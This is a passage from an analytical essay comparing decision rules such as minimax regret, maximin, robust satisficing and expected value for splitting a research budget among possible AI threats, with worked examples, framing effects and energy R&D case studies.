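As the good-enough threshold rises, the robust choice shifts from spreading the money to concentrating it. If returns diminish, spreading can still meet higher thresholds. With square-root returns, the funder can reach 4.3 points in all three worlds, or 6.2 in both A and B.

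Counting the worlds in which a plan meets the standard often produces a tie. At a standard of 3 points, the funder can cover any two threats with money left over. At 5 points, backing A, B or C alone meets the standard in one world, although A would remove 10 points and C only 6. The count ignores how far a result is above or below the standard, so under a 3-point standard, a plan that removes 2.9 points counts the same as one that removes none.

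The result depends heavily on a threshold that the funder has to choose. Mogensen and Thorstad found no guidance in the RDM literature on how small a regret must be to count as small, and presume that decision makers set the threshold themselves. In the example, raising the standard from 4.4 to 4.5 points ends the case for covering both A and B.

A funder can use a low standard as a minimum that it guarantees before maximising expected value. To remove at least 1 point whichever threat is real, it gives A 10 percent, B 12.5 percent and C 16.7 percent. It then adds the remaining 61 percent to A. This allocation has an expected value of 4.0 on the funder's best guess, compared with 5 for giving A everything. Each guaranteed point lowers expected value by a little under 1 point, so the funder can see how much it would lose before it chooses a minimum.

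### Whether counting brings probabilities back

A plan chosen using a single best guess of the probabilities may do badly under other probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that this objection also applies to several rules that use many sets of probabilities. Under one such rule, a plan is acceptable if it is best on at least one set, so a single unusual view is enough to justify it. Under maxmin expected utility, only the most pessimistic view of each plan counts, however many moderate views disagree.

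However, to say that a plan does badly on *most* of the sets, we need a way to measure how many there are. Mogensen and Thorstad worry that such a measure is really a probability, which people who reject probabilities under deep uncertainty cannot use. The statistician Leonard Savage had already argued that anyone who can assign probabilities to rival sets of probabilities can average them into a single set. If the funder in the example gives equal weight to every possible set, the average is one third each for A, B and C. The funder can then maximise expected value as usual, which means giving everything to A.

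Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible reply. If the evidence is too poor to support exact probabilities, no set of probabilities in the range is the correct one, so a measure of how many sets favour a plan is not the probability that the plan is right. They are unsure how many people this will persuade. RDM researchers often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that one set is correct and that nobody knows which.

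The reply does not work for a funder who counts worlds, because only one world is real. In 1972, Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta, who wrote one of the founding papers on robustness, noted that their count amounts to giving every outcome the same probability and scoring it 1 if it is acceptable and 0 if not. In the example, the allocation that meets the standard in the most worlds is the one most likely to meet it if A, B and C each have a probability of one third.

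A funder who accepts this might as well use its best-guess probabilities. With a standard of 3 points and probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, covering A and B gives an 80 percent chance of success, A and C give 70 percent, and B and C give 50 percent. The options are therefore no longer tied. A funder unwilling to commit to probabilities can report the point at which its choice would change, as Robalino and Lempert did.

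### Why settle for good enough

Herbert Simon introduced satisficing in the 1950s as a way of searching. A person sets a standard, considers options one at a time and takes the first that meets it. Thorstad gives the example of a shopper who wants a ripe, unblemished, medium-sized apple below a certain price. Looking at every apple in the shop would take more time than a slightly better apple is worth. A grant officer who reads proposals as they arrive could reasonably work the same way.

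That argument does not apply to a funder that already knows every possible allocation and only has to compare them. For such cases, the philosopher Michael Slote argued that a person may sometimes choose a good option even when a better one is just as easy to choose, such as selling a house for a large sum when another buyer would pay more. Critics find this hard to accept. In the example, a funder with a standard of 2 points could give 20 percent to A, 25 percent to B and 33 percent to C, and leave the rest unspent. This would meet its standard in every world, but the maximin shares would remove more risk in each one.

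Mogensen and Thorstad answer that meeting the standard can be necessary without being sufficient. The funder first keeps the plans that meet its standard in the widest range of scenarios, then rejects any plan that another beats, and can use further grounds to choose among those left. This avoids the rule's worst results, but the choice then depends largely on the further grounds, especially when plans meet the standard equally widely.

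A funder could look for the plan that is *best* on the most views, instead of plans that are good enough on many. Martin Starr proposed this rule, the *domain criterion*, in the 1960s. The funder considers every possible set of probabilities, gives them equal weight and picks the option that is best on the largest share. In the running example, giving everything to A is best on about 44 percent of the sets, everything to B on about a third and everything to C on 23 percent. With linear returns, a split is never better than its best component, so the rule concentrates the money even though its purpose is robustness.

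Mogensen and Thorstad compare the two rules to ways of voting, with each set of probabilities as a voter. Under Starr's rule, each voter backs only its favourite option, so similar options can split the vote. Suppose research on A comes in two almost identical versions, and each is best on half of the sets that favour A. Each version then gets about 22 percent of the votes, and B wins with a third, although the only change is the number of ways to work on A.

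Robust satisficing works like approval voting, in which each voter supports every acceptable candidate. If the standard is 4 points of expected value, A meets it on 36 percent of the sets and B on 25 percent. Dividing A into two versions leaves both at about 36 percent, so B does not win. The choice of standard still affects whether to split the money. An even split between A and B meets a standard of 3 points on 55 percent of the sets, compared with 49 percent for A alone, but meets a standard of 4 points on only 20 percent.

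This protection depends on a fixed threshold. RDM researchers often define "good enough" by regret, which changes when somebody adds an option. Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed threshold for this reason, and also because a catastrophe is bad whether or not anyone could have prevented it. Their argument shows that approval voting is better than backing favourites, but not that it is the best method, and they acknowledge that other methods with no threshold may do better.

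### Rules of thumb for organisations

These objections treat robust satisficing as a theory of which choice is right. Thorstad instead treats RDM, info-gap theory and similar methods as heuristics, meaning procedures that save effort by ignoring some information. An institution can believe that the right choice is the one with the highest expected value and still choose better by not trying to calculate expected values. A detailed probabilistic model of a deeply uncertain problem may be too expensive to build, consultants may refuse to build one, and a complex model may fit a few noisy observations so closely that it predicts badly.

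Thorstad argues that the methods particularly suit institutions, because institutions can afford computer models and often face decisions important enough to justify the cost. Institutions also have to reach decisions among people with different views, and the methods usually include formal consultation with those people. Thorstad answers the objection that the choice rules are old by saying that the new part is the guidance on how to build a model, find options and decide when to stop. That reply is convincing for a method such as RDM, but the objection still applies to anyone who defends a particular final rule as new.

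There is little evidence that heuristics such as RDM work for decisions with effects decades away. Mogensen and Thorstad note that existing studies of RDM examine how people use and perceive its tools, not its long-run results. Traditional methods have done badly on some deeply uncertain problems, but this does not show that RDM would have done better. The case for RDM is also weaker for a funder that can already put its options and estimates into a small table, because calculating expected value would take a minute and RDM would save little effort.

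### Proposals to plan for AI in this way

In 2026, several researchers recommended planning of this kind for advanced AI. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use AGI forecasts to build scenarios rather than to prepare for a single date. They compare AGI to a crisis over Taiwan, which defence planners prepare for without first agreeing how likely it is. They also think preparing for the most demanding scenarios often produces tools that work in easier ones, which is an argument for investments useful across many futures.

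Sarma and colleagues say the plans should come with triggers for reassessment, such as AI systems completing software projects lasting several weeks without help, or AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. A funder could learn from these triggers that time is running short, but not whether the real danger is misuse, misaligned systems or a slow loss of human control. The funder in the running example needed to learn which threat was real before it could benefit from holding money back. Sarma and colleagues also warn that, if AGI arrives in the late 2020s, decision makers may have to act before the evidence settles.

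*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to what governments should be able to do in an AI crisis. It notes that influenza topped Britain's national risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not anticipate a virus that people without symptoms could spread, as happened with COVID-19. The paper instead proposes listing many different scenarios and finding the abilities that would help in most of them, such as bringing institutions together quickly or shutting down a deployed system.

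Researchers collected 28 scenarios of four kinds: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks using AI, and cyberattacks using AI. They varied three features within each kind, such as whether someone intended the harm, to avoid similar scenarios. For each scenario, they judged whether each government ability would be relevant, whether a government could use it without preparation, whether anything could replace it, how much it would help, and what harm it might cause. A government can apply different standards to the same ratings and count the scenarios in which each ability passes.

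Under most standards, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top. When Mengesha and colleagues counted only abilities that would change the course of a crisis, mobilising institutions passed in 4 percent of scenarios, while containing a deployed system rose to 32 percent. In the running example, a low standard also favoured broad usefulness, and a high one favoured a strong effect in fewer cases. If the rankings hold across most standards, governments could begin with the top-ranked abilities before they agree on how much risk to accept.

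The evidence for that is thin so far. The team rated only 13 of its 65 abilities, each at most twice, and made the ratings itself instead of asking a panel of experts. It presents the results as an illustration of the method and says that planning by capability "has yet to be applied seriously to AI", although the US and British governments use it for other emergencies.

Mengesha and colleagues concede that weighting every scenario equally is not neutral, because the choice of scenarios then determines the weights. They cite an American planning list in which 12 of 15 scenarios involved terrorism, so abilities useful against terrorism looked valuable in most scenarios. Mogensen and Thorstad found the same problem in counting worlds. The method also ranks abilities without determining how much money each should get. A research funder could use the ranking to decide which programmes to look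 at first, but would need returns curves and another rule to set the shares.

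## How the description of the problem changes the answer

Before a funder can apply any rule, somebody has to decide which worlds to list, which options to allow and how to measure success. These choices make up the *framing* of the problem, and reasonable people make them differently. Changing them one at a time in the running example shows how much each rule's answer depends on them.

### Splitting a threat in two

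Suppose the funder learns that threat A is two threats, A1 and A2, each with a probability of 0.25. Research on one does nothing about the other, and spending the whole budget on either removes 10 points if that threat is real. Before the split, minimax regret gave A 49 percent of the money and C 15 percent. Now it gives A1 and A2 about 38 percent each (77 percent in total), B 23 percent and C nothing. The combined share for A1 and A2 is larger because there is one more world in which the funder could regret missing 10 points, and limiting that regret takes money.

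Dividing A has the opposite effect under expected value. A dollar spent on A1 pays off half as often as a dollar spent on A did, so the weights are 2.5 for each half of A, 2.4 for B and 1.2 for C. B is only slightly behind, and it would get everything if its probability rose from 0.3 to 0.32 at C's expense. If A is divided into three equal parts, each part is worth 1.7 in expectation, so expected value gives the whole budget to B, while minimax regret gives 88 percent to A. With five parts, minimax regret gives A everything.

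If the same research serves both halves of A, splitting A does not change the minimax regret choice. The table then has two identical columns, and the duplicate adds no new regret. It adds no new worst case either, so the maximin choice also stays the same. Milnor called this property column duplication and listed it among the conditions that a rule for choosing without probabilities might satisfy. His *Games Against Nature* (1951), a RAND memorandum, began the comparison of such rules by the axioms they obey.

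In an intermediate case, A1 and A2 need different research but the funder has never noticed. Whoever runs its programme on A divides the money evenly between the two, so spending the whole budget on A would remove 5 points whichever half was real. If the table has a single column for A, with a payoff of 5, minimax regret gives A 19 percent of the budget, B 49 and C 32. If it has a column for each half, minimax regret gives A 77 percent. The dangers, the research and the probabilities are the same in both tables, but the second measures regret against a funder who knew which half was real and removed 10 points by spending everything on it. Maximin gives A 41 percent with either table, and expected value produces the same near tie.

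Rules that treat every listed world as equally likely can change their answer when one world is listed as two, even if the two have identical payoffs. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, gives an example with two options. The first is worth 8 in the first world and 2 in the second, and the other is worth 1 and 7. With equal probabilities, the first option wins by 5 to 4. Splitting the second world into two with the same payoffs gives each of the three worlds a probability of one third, and the second option wins by 5 to 4. In the running example, equal probabilities favour A, but listing B as two worlds that the same research would address doubles B's chance relative to A's and moves the whole budget to B.

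The obvious conclusion is that a good rule should ignore duplicate worlds. Gustafsson argues that this asks too much, because it conflicts with four other conditions that seem just as reasonable:

- Adding an option does not change how two existing options compare.
- Two options that differ only by swapping the results of two worlds, neither of them more probable than the other, are equally good.
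- An option that is never worse than another and sometimes better is preferable to it.
- The ranking is transitive, so if one option is at least as good as a second, and the second as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third.

The proof starts with one option worth 2 in one world and 1 in another, and a second option worth 1 and 2. By the swapping condition, they are equally good. If the second world is instead described as two worlds, the options are worth (2, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 2). If duplicates do not matter, they are still equally good. But (1, 2, 2) is also as good as (2, 2, 1), because they differ only by a swap. So (2, 1, 1) must be as good as (2, 2, 1), even though (2, 2, 1) is better in the middle world and equal in the others.

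Every rule therefore gives up at least one of the five conditions. Minimax regret is unaffected by duplicates, but adding an option can change how it ranks two others. It can also fail to rank an option above one that is never better. Maximin has the second fault but not the first.

Gustafsson also considers a principled way to count worlds, treating two as distinct only if some possible option would turn out differently in them. For a research funder, this means counting threats by the research that would address them. That is sensible, but Gustafsson expects it would make the number of worlds explode. For AI it probably would, because for almost any two versions of a threat, some specialised project would have different results against each. Existing lists differ in how finely they divide the dangers. Shah and colleagues use four areas, Clarke and colleagues asked about five scenarios,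 and the MIT survey covered 24 kinds of risk.

### Adding an unlikely world

Suppose somebody proposes a fourth threat, D, with a probability of 1 percent. Spending the whole budget on D would remove 20 points if D is real. Minimax regret gives D 64 percent of the money, A 27, B 9 and C nothing. The rule doesn't use probabilities, so D would get the same 64 percent if its probability were one in a million. If the claimed payoff were 100 points instead of 20, D would get 91 percent.

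Under expected value, D gets no money because its weight is 0.2 and A's is nearly 5. Research can remove at most 100 points of risk, so a threat with a 1 percent probability can never have a weight above 1, whatever its payoff. With logarithmic returns, D gets about 2 percent of the money.

Large payoffs are also the estimates most likely to be wrong, as Smith and Winkler's optimizer's curse implies, and claims about research on a threat that has not appeared are hard to check. Minimax regret therefore favors whoever claims the largest payoff. Maximin has the opposite weakness, because although it gives D only 11 percent of the budget, it would give nearly all of it to a threat on which research achieved almost nothing.

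Once D is in the table, C's payoff could be anything from zero to 7.2 points without changing how the money is divided. In *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty*, Zachary (2016) proved a general result of this kind for planners who choose a single quantity, such as how much to build or spend. The result assumes that the cost curve is convex in every scenario, meaning that each further unit saves less, or costs more, than the one before. Under either minimax regret or a rule that minimises the largest cost, there are then always two scenarios that determine the answer by themselves.

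A graph of regret against the quantity chosen, with one curve for each scenario, shows why. At each quantity, the highest curve gives the worst regret, and the planner picks the quantity where that worst regret is lowest. Usually a falling curve crosses a rising one there, so choosing slightly less raises the regret on the falling curve, and choosing slightly more raises it on the rising one. The other curves pass below the crossing, and they can move without changing the answer as long as they stay below it.

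Manski's formula for two uncertain options works the same way. Misalignment research got 54 percent because it could be better than misuse research by up to 7 points and worse by up to 6. Adding a hundred scenarios with smaller gaps would not change that share, but adding one in which misalignment research was better by 14 points would raise it to 70 percent.

Zachary applied the result to a real decision. Each year, the operator of Britain's electricity system recommends how much generating capacity the country should secure for a winter several years ahead. Its 2015 report considered 19 scenarios for the winter of 2019–20. Five were major scenarios for supply and demand, and the other 14, called sensitivities, were variations on them, such as a cold winter. In each scenario, the cost was £49,000 a year for every megawatt secured plus £17,000 for every megawatt-hour of unmet demand.

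Minimax regret gives 47.8 gigawatts. Two of the 14 variations determine that figure, one combining slow progress with low demand and the other combining high consumer use with cold weather. The five major scenarios behind the report's picture of the future do not affect it. The operator instead recommended 47.9 gigawatts, to get a figure that exactly suited one of its listed scenarios.

In this case the dependence did little harm. Equal probabilities on all 19 scenarios would have given 48.0 gigawatts, and equal probabilities on the five major ones 47.7. Zachary explains that the regret curves had nearly the same shape, each shifted sideways from the next, and that the scenarios were spread fairly evenly between the extremes. Neither condition holds in the AI example once D is added, because D's payoff is twice the next largest and its probability is tiny.

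*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) reports that the operator's 2017 recommendation held up when the operator tested it against changes in the scenarios, but that in 2021 a government panel of technical experts was still concerned about how extreme the two deciding scenarios were. Anderson and Zachary conclude that planners who avoid arbitrary probabilities often end up choosing a few scenarios in a similarly arbitrary way.

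Their paper extends the theorem to several quantities. If a planner chooses *n* quantities, at most *n* + 1 scenarios determine the answer. A funder dividing a budget among three threats chooses two shares, since the third is whatever remains, so at most three scenarios matter, even if its analysts have listed thousands.

The limit disappears when each project must be funded fully or not at all, but the choice is no less sensitive to which scenarios are included. Anderson and Zachary construct a case with three projects and five scenarios in which the minimax regret choice is to fund no projects. Removing any one scenario changes the choice to funding only the second project, only the third, the first and second, the first and third, or all three, depending on which scenario is removed.

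They suggest a compromise in which the planner marks some scenarios as core and states only that each extreme variant is less likely than its core scenario. The planner then minimises the largest *expected* regret over all probabilities that fit those statements. Suppose the funder will say nothing about the chances of A, B and C, but is sure that D is at most a tenth as likely as A. D's share falls from 64 percent to nothing, and the others get 60, 32 and 9 percent. One weak statement about probability removes the problem, and most funders could make one without claiming to know the odds.

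### Changing the scale

So far regret has been in percentage points. Suppose the funder instead measures it as a fraction of the best achievable result. If A is real, giving A the share *a* achieves the fraction *a* of that result, so the regret is 1 − *a*. If B or C is real, the regret is 1 − *b* or 1 − *c*. The payoffs of 10, 8 and 6 cancel out, so the largest regret is smallest when each threat gets a third. An equal split also minimizes the largest regret under square-root returns, or any other curve that all the threats share.

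A funder who uses relative regret in effect ignores how much research on each threat would achieve. A threat gets as much money as the others even if spending the whole budget on it would remove only a hundredth of a point of risk. Relative regret makes sense when the size of the stakes is irrelevant, such as when comparing how well two managers used very different budgets, but for a funder trying to prevent a catastrophe, 10 points of risk matter more than 6.

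Another natural scale is the fraction of the risk that research removes. Suppose again that the risk without research is 30 percent in world A, 20 in B and 10 in C. Spending the whole budget on the real threat would then remove a third of the risk in A, two fifths in B and three fifths in C. On this scale, minimax regret gives A 16 percent of the budget, B 30 and C 53, the reverse of the order on the original scale. Expected value can also be miscalculated by using these fractions, but its defenders have a reason to insist on percentage points, because only those average to the overall chance of catastrophe.

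Even researchers who agree on minimax regret can get different answers by stating the objective differently. In *Minimax-Regret Sample Selection in Randomized Experiments*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) ask how a trial should divide a fixed number of places among groups of patients who may respond differently. If doctors can treat each group differently and want the best average result, each group's places should be proportional to its population share raised to the power two thirds. If a single decision has to cover everyone, they should be proportional to the share itself. If the aim is to limit the regret of the worst-off group, the groups should get equal places, provided their results are equally noisy. With two groups, a minority that makes up 20 percent of the population would get 28, 20 or 50 percent of the places, respectively, under these three objectives.

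### Options that nobody chooses

The next change leaves the worlds alone and alters the menu. Suppose a funder must choose between two programmes that it cannot combine. Programme P removes 10 points if world 1 is real and nothing if world 2 is real, while programme Q removes 4 and 5. Under minimax regret P wins, since its largest regret is 5 and Q's is 6. Then a third proposal, R, arrives:

| Programme | Points removed in world 1 | Points removed in world 2 | Largest regret without R | Largest regret with R |
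|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Q | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| R | 0 | 9 | (not available) | 10 |

R has the largest regret of the three, so the funder rejects it. But R scores 9 points in world 2, where P scores zero, so adding R as an option increases P's regret, and the funder switches from P to Q.

This breaks the first of Gustafsson's four conditions. Decision theorists usually call this condition independence of irrelevant alternatives. Milnor called his version row adjunction, since each option is a row of the table. *Decision-Making under Ignorance* connects the condition to a postulate of the statistician Herman Chernoff, under which a new option may displace the old choice only if the new option is chosen.

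Without this condition, comparisons can be circular. Take three programmes and three worlds, with X worth (3, 1, 0), Y worth (0, 3, 2) and Z worth (2, 0, 4). When only two programmes are compared, the one with the larger advantage in any single world has the smaller maximum regret. So X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X. A committee that compared two programmes and then compared the winner with the third would always fund the one it considered last.

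Anderson and Zachary show that somebody could exploit this. If an option is the best one in at least one scenario, adding a suitable decoy can always make it the minimax-regret choice. Suppose the funder in the running example must give its whole budget to one threat. It picks A, whose largest regret is 8. Somebody who wants the money to go to C then proposes a project that would remove 13 points if C is real but add 5 if A is real. Nobody funds the project, but with it on the list the largest regret is 13 for A or B and 10 for C, so C gets the budget.

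The effect also appears when nobody is trying to manipulate the result. In another of their examples, minimax regret picks only Y from three independent projects, X, Y and Z, but picks both X and Y if Z is withdrawn. An applicant could therefore lose a grant because of a rival proposal that was not going to be funded anyway.

The answer can also depend on whether decisions are made separately or together. Suppose a project costs 3 in one scenario and saves 4 in another. Rejecting it risks a regret of 4 and accepting it risks 3, so an officer using minimax regret accepts it. Two officers who each consider one such project will fund both. A committee that considers the two together will fund only one, because funding both risks a regret of 6, funding neither risks 8 and funding one risks 4.

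Defenders of minimax regret reply that the condition is too strict for a rule based on regret. Regret compares a choice with the best available option in each world, and adding R changed the best option in world 2. Before R was added, the maximum regret from choosing P was 5 points, and afterwards it was 9. Anderson and Zachary describe eight axioms from the economist Jörg Stoye that together imply minimax regret, including weaker forms of independence. Under one of these, a new option cannot change the decision if some existing option does at least as well in every world, unless the new option is itself chosen. R does better than every existing option in world 2, so the axiom allows it to change the decision.

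Whether this is convincing depends on why the funder cares about regret. A government agency that must later explain why it did not do better may reasonably care about what other options it had. But R's existence does not change the chance of surviving under P or Q. If the funder learns something new about world 2 from R's arrival, for example that research there is more promising than it thought, it should revise the payoffs of P and Q. Otherwise, R's arrival is no reason to switch.

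Combining the regrets in a different way does not avoid the difficulty. Anderson and Zachary prove that with at least three options, any rule that minimises a continuous, never-decreasing function of the regrets and satisfies independence is equivalent to minimising expected cost for some set of probabilities. They propose measuring regret against the median option instead of the best one, which makes decoys less effective. Still, minimax regret came close to the lowest achievable average cost in a simulation with two equally likely scenarios and three options whose costs were random numbers between 0 and 1. Its choices cost 0.329 on average, compared with 0.343 for minimising the worst cost and 0.325 for the best possible choice without knowing the scenario.

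### How people divide money among headings

Minimax regret gave threat A more money when A appeared under two headings, and an equal split would raise A's share from a third to a half. People who have never heard of either rule often do something similar. Thaler and Benartzi (2001), in *Naive Diversification Strategies in Defined Contribution Saving Plans*, found that some savers divide their pension contributions evenly among the funds their plan offers. Pflug and colleagues recount that people in the experiments who saw more share funds on the list put more of their money in shares, although their own circumstances had not changed.

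*Offering versus Choice in 401(k) Plans* (Huberman and Jiang, 2006) qualifies this with data on American employees, including 20,268 who joined their pension plans in 2001. About two thirds split their contributions evenly among the few funds they had picked, rather than among all the funds on offer. The data gave no statistical support to the idea that a longer list of share funds led people to hold more shares. Splitting money evenly can be sensible when people have chosen the funds themselves, but if they split it across every fund listed, whoever wrote the list decides the allocation.

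Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, found that the way options were grouped affected how people divided money among beneficiaries, spread enjoyable experiences over future periods and chose from menus. In one study, business students picked snacks from a menu. Some menus listed cookies and crackers under separate headings and grouped fruits with vegetables, while others grouped cookies with crackers and listed fruits and vegetables separately. The snacks were the same, but the students' choices shifted with the headings. In a fifth study, the effect was weaker among some people than among others.

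In one of these experiments, people choosing sweets from bowls tended to spread their choices across the bowls, whatever each contained. Zax, Bass and colleagues later ran three versions with 300 participants in all and found no clear effect. They do not dispute that grouping matters in general, but physical arrangement may influence choices less than a written heading does.

Grant committees work mostly with written headings. If the form lists misuse, misalignment and structural risks, an even-handed committee will lean towards giving each a third of the money. If it lists biological misuse, cyberattacks, misalignment and structural risks, the same committee will lean towards giving half to the two kinds of misuse. No experiment has tested this on funders of AI safety, and experienced grant-makers may be less susceptible than students choosing snacks. A committee could easily check whether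 the headings affect its own decisions by giving half its members one version of the form and half the other.

### Different measures, different rankings

Even after the funders have settled the worlds, the menu and the scale, the choice of measure can reorder the plans. In *Robustness Metrics*, McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018) compared 11 measures of robustness on three sets of water management plans: 72 for supplying southern Adelaide, tested in 125 scenarios; 19 for operating Lake Como in Italy; and 11 for flood protection on an invented river modelled on part of the Rhine. For every pair of plans, they checked whether two measures agreed on which plan was better. Unrelated measures would agree about half the time.

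| Measures compared | Adelaide, water supply | Lake Como, flooding | Lake Como, irrigation | Invented river, flood damage | Invented river, casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin and minimax regret | 46% | 98% | 90% | 98% | 89% |
| Maximin and equal-weight average | 41% | 95% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Best case and minimax regret | 92% | 50% | 78% | 96% | 71% |

On Adelaide's water supply, maximin and minimax regret agreed less than half the time. Minimax regret agreed more with the most optimistic measure, which judges each plan by its best result. On flooding at Lake Como, it agreed more with the most pessimistic measure. A funder who picks minimax regret as a moderate option between these two measures cannot know beforehand which it will resemble.

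McPhail and colleagues trace disagreement between measures to two sources. The measures may process the results differently, for example by using one scenario or all of them, and the plans' ranking may change from one scenario to the next. If one plan beats another in every scenario, all the measures in the table rank that pair the same way. The more consistent the ranking, the less the choice of measure matters, which explains why these measures rarely gave different rankings for the invented river.

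Plans for dividing money among threats perform about as inconsistently as plans can, since each is best in a different world. Expected value ranks four allocations from the running example (everything to A, equal thirds, the maximin shares and the minimax-regret shares) in the opposite order from maximin. Minimax regret agrees with each of them on three of the six pairs. *How robust is a robust policy*, which compared five measures on a plan for Europe's energy system, recommends using several because they emphasise different things. That is reasonable advice for finding a plan's weaknesses, but when the measures reverse each other's rankings, the funder still has to decide which one to follow.

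### Expected value's own weak point

Expected value worked well under the earlier changes to the problem. Splitting A changed its answer only when the split changed what a dollar could do, an improbable threat got almost nothing, and adding an option could not change how the others compared. The drawback is that its answer depends on the probabilities. A modest change in the best guess moved the whole budget from A to B, while the rules that use no probabilities gave the same answer as before.

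The description of a problem can also affect the probabilities people assign. People who spread money evenly over the headings they are given may well do the same with probability. That might help to explain why the median answers in the survey by Clarke and colleagues were so close, though individual answers were not. If listing A twice in a survey makes respondents think A more likely, a funder who uses the survey's figures has the splitting problem again, and it is harder to notice because the figures look like evidence. Researchers could test how serious this is by asking the same experts about a coarse list and a fine one, then checking whether the probabilities on the fine list add up to those on the coarse one.

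The table shows how each rule responds to the changes in the running example. Each entry lists the percentage shares for A, B and C in that order, then D's where there is one, with the two halves of A added together. The rule in the last row tries to reach a standard of 3 points in as many worlds as possible.

| Rule | Original example | A split, separate research | A split, shared research | D added (1 percent, payoff 20) | Best guess moves to 0.35, 0.45, 0.2 |
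|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, straight-line returns | 100, 0, 0 | 100, 0, 0 (B almost ties) | 100, 0, 0 | 100, 0, 0; D 0 | 0, 100, 0 |
| Expected value, logarithmic returns | 58, 28, 14 | 58, 28, 14 | 58, 28, 14 | 57, 27, 14; D 2 | 42, 43, 14 |
| Expected value, every listed world equally likely | 100, 0, 0 | 100, 0, 0 | 100, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0; D 100 | 100, 0, 0 |
| Maximin | 26, 32, 43 | 41, 25, 34 | 26, 32, 43 | 23, 28, 38; D 11 | 26, 32, 43 |
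| Minimax regret, in points | 49, 36, 15 | 77, 23, 0 | 49, 36, 15 | 27, 9, 0; D 64 | 49, 36, 15 |
| Minimax regret, as a fraction of the best result | 33, 33, 33 | 50, 25, 25 | 33, 33, 33 | 25, 25, 25; D 25 | 33, 33, 33 |
| Most worlds reaching 3 points | Any two threats | A and B | A with B or C | A and D, with B or C | Any two threats |

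## What happened when energy research budgets were set by several rules

The running example uses invented figures, so it shows how the rules behave but not how far they would disagree over a real budget. The closest documented case is public research on low-carbon energy, where researchers have applied several of these rules to the same set of possible budgets, using estimates from experts. These studies were computer exercises meant to inform governments, not records of budgets that a government adopted.

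Dividing money for energy research has much in common with dividing it for AI safety research. Chan and Diaz Anadon (2016), in *Improving Decision Making for Public R&D Investment in Energy*, describe projects with large but highly uncertain returns that can help or hinder one another. Baker, Bosetti and Diaz Anadon, in *Energy Policy Special Issue on Defining Robust Energy R&D Portfolios*, say that solar power and storage may make each other more valuable, while nuclear power and carbon capture may compete for the same role. Experts disagree about what the research would achieve, and the benefits arrive decades later.

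Energy research budgets are also easier to set than AI safety budgets. Energy has prices and a long record, so an economic model can estimate what a cheaper solar panel would be worth. Its payoffs also come in degrees. A panel whose cost falls by a third is worth something in most futures, whereas research on threat A is worth nothing in worlds B and C.

### Three teams of experts and 243 budgets

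Baker, Olaleye and Aleluia Reis used expert interviews that separate teams had conducted at the University of Massachusetts (UMass), Harvard and the Fondazione Eni Enrico Mattei (FEEM), an Italian research institute. The experts gave probabilities for the future cost or efficiency of five technologies if public funding were low, middling or high. The technologies were solar panels, nuclear fission, electricity from plant matter (bioelectricity), liquid biofuels, and carbon capture, which traps carbon dioxide and stores it. Three funding levels for each of the five technologies make 243 possible portfolios.

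To estimate the value of better technology, they used GCAM, a computer model of the world's energy system and economy. They ran it on 1,000 combinations of technology costs and efficiencies and recorded how much it would cost to limit emissions in each. A portfolio changes how likely each combination is, so they could reuse the same runs for every team and portfolio by changing the weight given to each run. They then added climate damage and the research budget, counting each research dollar four times because it might displace other valuable research. Counting it twice or eight times gave nearly identical results.

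Researchers compared three rules for setting energy research budgets. The first averaged the teams' estimates and picked the portfolio with the lowest expected cost. The second, maxmin expected utility, took the highest expected cost any team gave for each portfolio and picked the portfolio for which that figure was lowest. The third, minimax regret applied to expected costs, measured how much more each portfolio would cost than the best portfolio on the same team's estimates, and picked the portfolio whose largest such gap was smallest.

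The worst-case rule tended to spend less than the average, and minimax regret tended to spend more. Baker, Olaleye and Aleluia Reis explain that under minimax regret the most optimistic team usually determines the choice, because it sees the most to lose from funding too little. They recommended neither rule, and suggested checking the estimates where the rules disagreed most, which was on nuclear power and carbon capture. The nuclear estimates that differed most from the others came from very few experts, and those for carbon capture relied heavily on one team.

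### What each rule chose

Baker, Bosetti and Salo (2020), in *Robust Portfolio Decision Analysis*, repeated the exercise with the same experts and economic model, but with a fixed goal of keeping warming to about 2°C. The table shows how each choice divides its budget, in percentages. Budgets range from 16 for the cheapest of the 243 portfolios to 417 for the most expensive. The paper labels these figures millions of dollars a year, which looks far too small for national programmes, so the ratios are more reliable than the amounts. The last column, calculated from the paper's expected costs, gives the largest regret across the three teams in billions of dollars.

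| Estimates and rule | Solar | Nuclear | Biofuels | Bioelectricity | Carbon capture | Budget | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMass alone | 4 | 41 | 8 | 36 | 11 | 47 | 2,695 |
| Harvard alone, or FEEM alone | 14 | 8 | 1 | 7 | 70 | 239 | 4,861 |
| All three, equal weight | 3 | 33 | 6 | 29 | 29 | 59 | 1,687 |
| All three, minimax regret | 5 | 25 | 26 | 22 | 22 | 78 | 1,416 |
| All three, worst case | 14 | 8 | 1 | 7 | 70 | 239 | 4,861 |

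Minimax regret spreads the money almost evenly over four technologies. Using the average of the three teams' estimates, its portfolio costs only 0.6 percent more than the one chosen by equal weighting. The worst-case rule puts 70 percent into carbon capture, and its portfolio costs about 4 percent more.

In the running example, maximin spread the money because the worst world changed as the money moved. Here the worst case hardly changes, because FEEM's experts expect the highest costs for every portfolio in contention. The rule therefore picks the portfolio that is best by FEEM's estimates, and the other two teams' estimates don't affect the choice. Similarly, maximin applied to final outcomes gave everything to world A for as long as A stayed the worst.

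The choice of experts mattered more than the choice between equal weights and minimax regret. Switching from the UMass team to the Harvard team multiplied the budget by five, while switching from equal weights to minimax regret raised it by a third. The worst-case rule changed the budget by as much as a change of team because it in effect switched to one team's estimates. The effects of rule and team are not fully separable, since all three rules would have picked the same portfolio if the teams had agreed.

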